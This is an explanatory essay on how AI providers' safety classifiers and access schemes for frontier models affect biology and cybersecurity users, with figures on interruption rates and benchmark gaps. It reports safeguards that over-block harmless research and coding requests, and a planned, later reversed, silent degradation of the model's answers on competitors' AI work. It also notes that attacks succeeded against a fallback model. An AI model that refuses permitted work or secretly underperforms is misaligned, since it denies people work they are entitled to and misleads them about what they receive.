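Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) defends this decision on the grounds that it let everyone else use the model weeks or months earlier. It also explains that a narrower block is hard to design because legitimate research can involve dangerous material, and someone planning an attack can describe their work as ordinary research. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from toxic parts of snake venom.

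Users soon complained about the safeguards. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that harmless requests triggered them and that some sessions stopped mid-task. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, cutting the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 could then help people interpret laboratory results or understand symptoms, but Anthropic said it still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

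The safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of all Fable 5 sessions at launch, but the rate could be much higher for the people they affect most. If 20 of every 1,000 sessions belonged to biologists and the classifiers interrupted all 20, that would add only two percentage points to the overall rate.

Security work has similar problems. According to Poireault, the classifier that stopped the June jailbreak also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting ordinary users look for software flaws but not write exploits for them. It expected this and other changes to cut interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards by about 60% per session in Claude Code.

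On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) attributes the 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity safeguards lowering performance on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. That is reasonable because the underlying model is identical, although some of the gap could be random variation. paddo also notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of the system was on the weaker replacement model. Switching models mid-task may therefore make an agent easier to attack.

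Users can at least take a switch into account if they know about it. Anthropic originally planned to weaken some of Fable 5's work on competing AI models without telling the user, so a researcher could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model could do. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) believed it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind. Anthropic later reversed the decision.

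### What access schemes cost

An access scheme can admit the wrong people. VKTR, a business technology site, ran a headline that an unauthorised group had reportedly got into Anthropic's restricted model days after its launch. This is thin evidence, and it doesn't show whether the vetting failed or somebody used an approved customer's login. Better identity checks would help in the first case, and closer account monitoring in the second. OpenAI says it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

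The schemes can also exclude people who would use the model well. In June Anthropic had no clear timeline for opening Mythos 5 to more vetted users. In September it offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, though it was working with the government to expand access at home and abroad. That limit excluded hospitals in Portugal, for example, even though they face many of the same attackers as US hospitals.

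OpenAI's terms for organisations are particularly hard for small groups to meet. A large bank can accept unlimited liability and reserve a separate account for its security staff, but a charity with one part-time technician may not be able to. Individuals can apply separately. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI also plans to widen access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. These figures don't show how many attacks the excluded defenders could have prevented, or how many the restrictions did prevent.

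OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have limited time to strengthen their systems before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. The argument favours giving defenders access quickly, even if vetting sometimes fails. It is fairly strong for software flaws, because a defender who finds one can often fix it, and attackers will eventually find it with other models. It is much weaker for biology, because nobody can patch the human body like software, and a single mistaken approval could contribute to a catastrophe. A provider therefore has good reason to relax its cybersecurity restrictions sooner than its biology ones, as Anthropic has done.

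A provider can also share some of a restricted model's benefits without giving people the model. Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1 in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. The customer gets a list of flaws and repairs but can't ask the model for an exploit. The list would still be dangerous if the code belonged to somebody else, so the provider has to check that customers scan only code they are responsible for.
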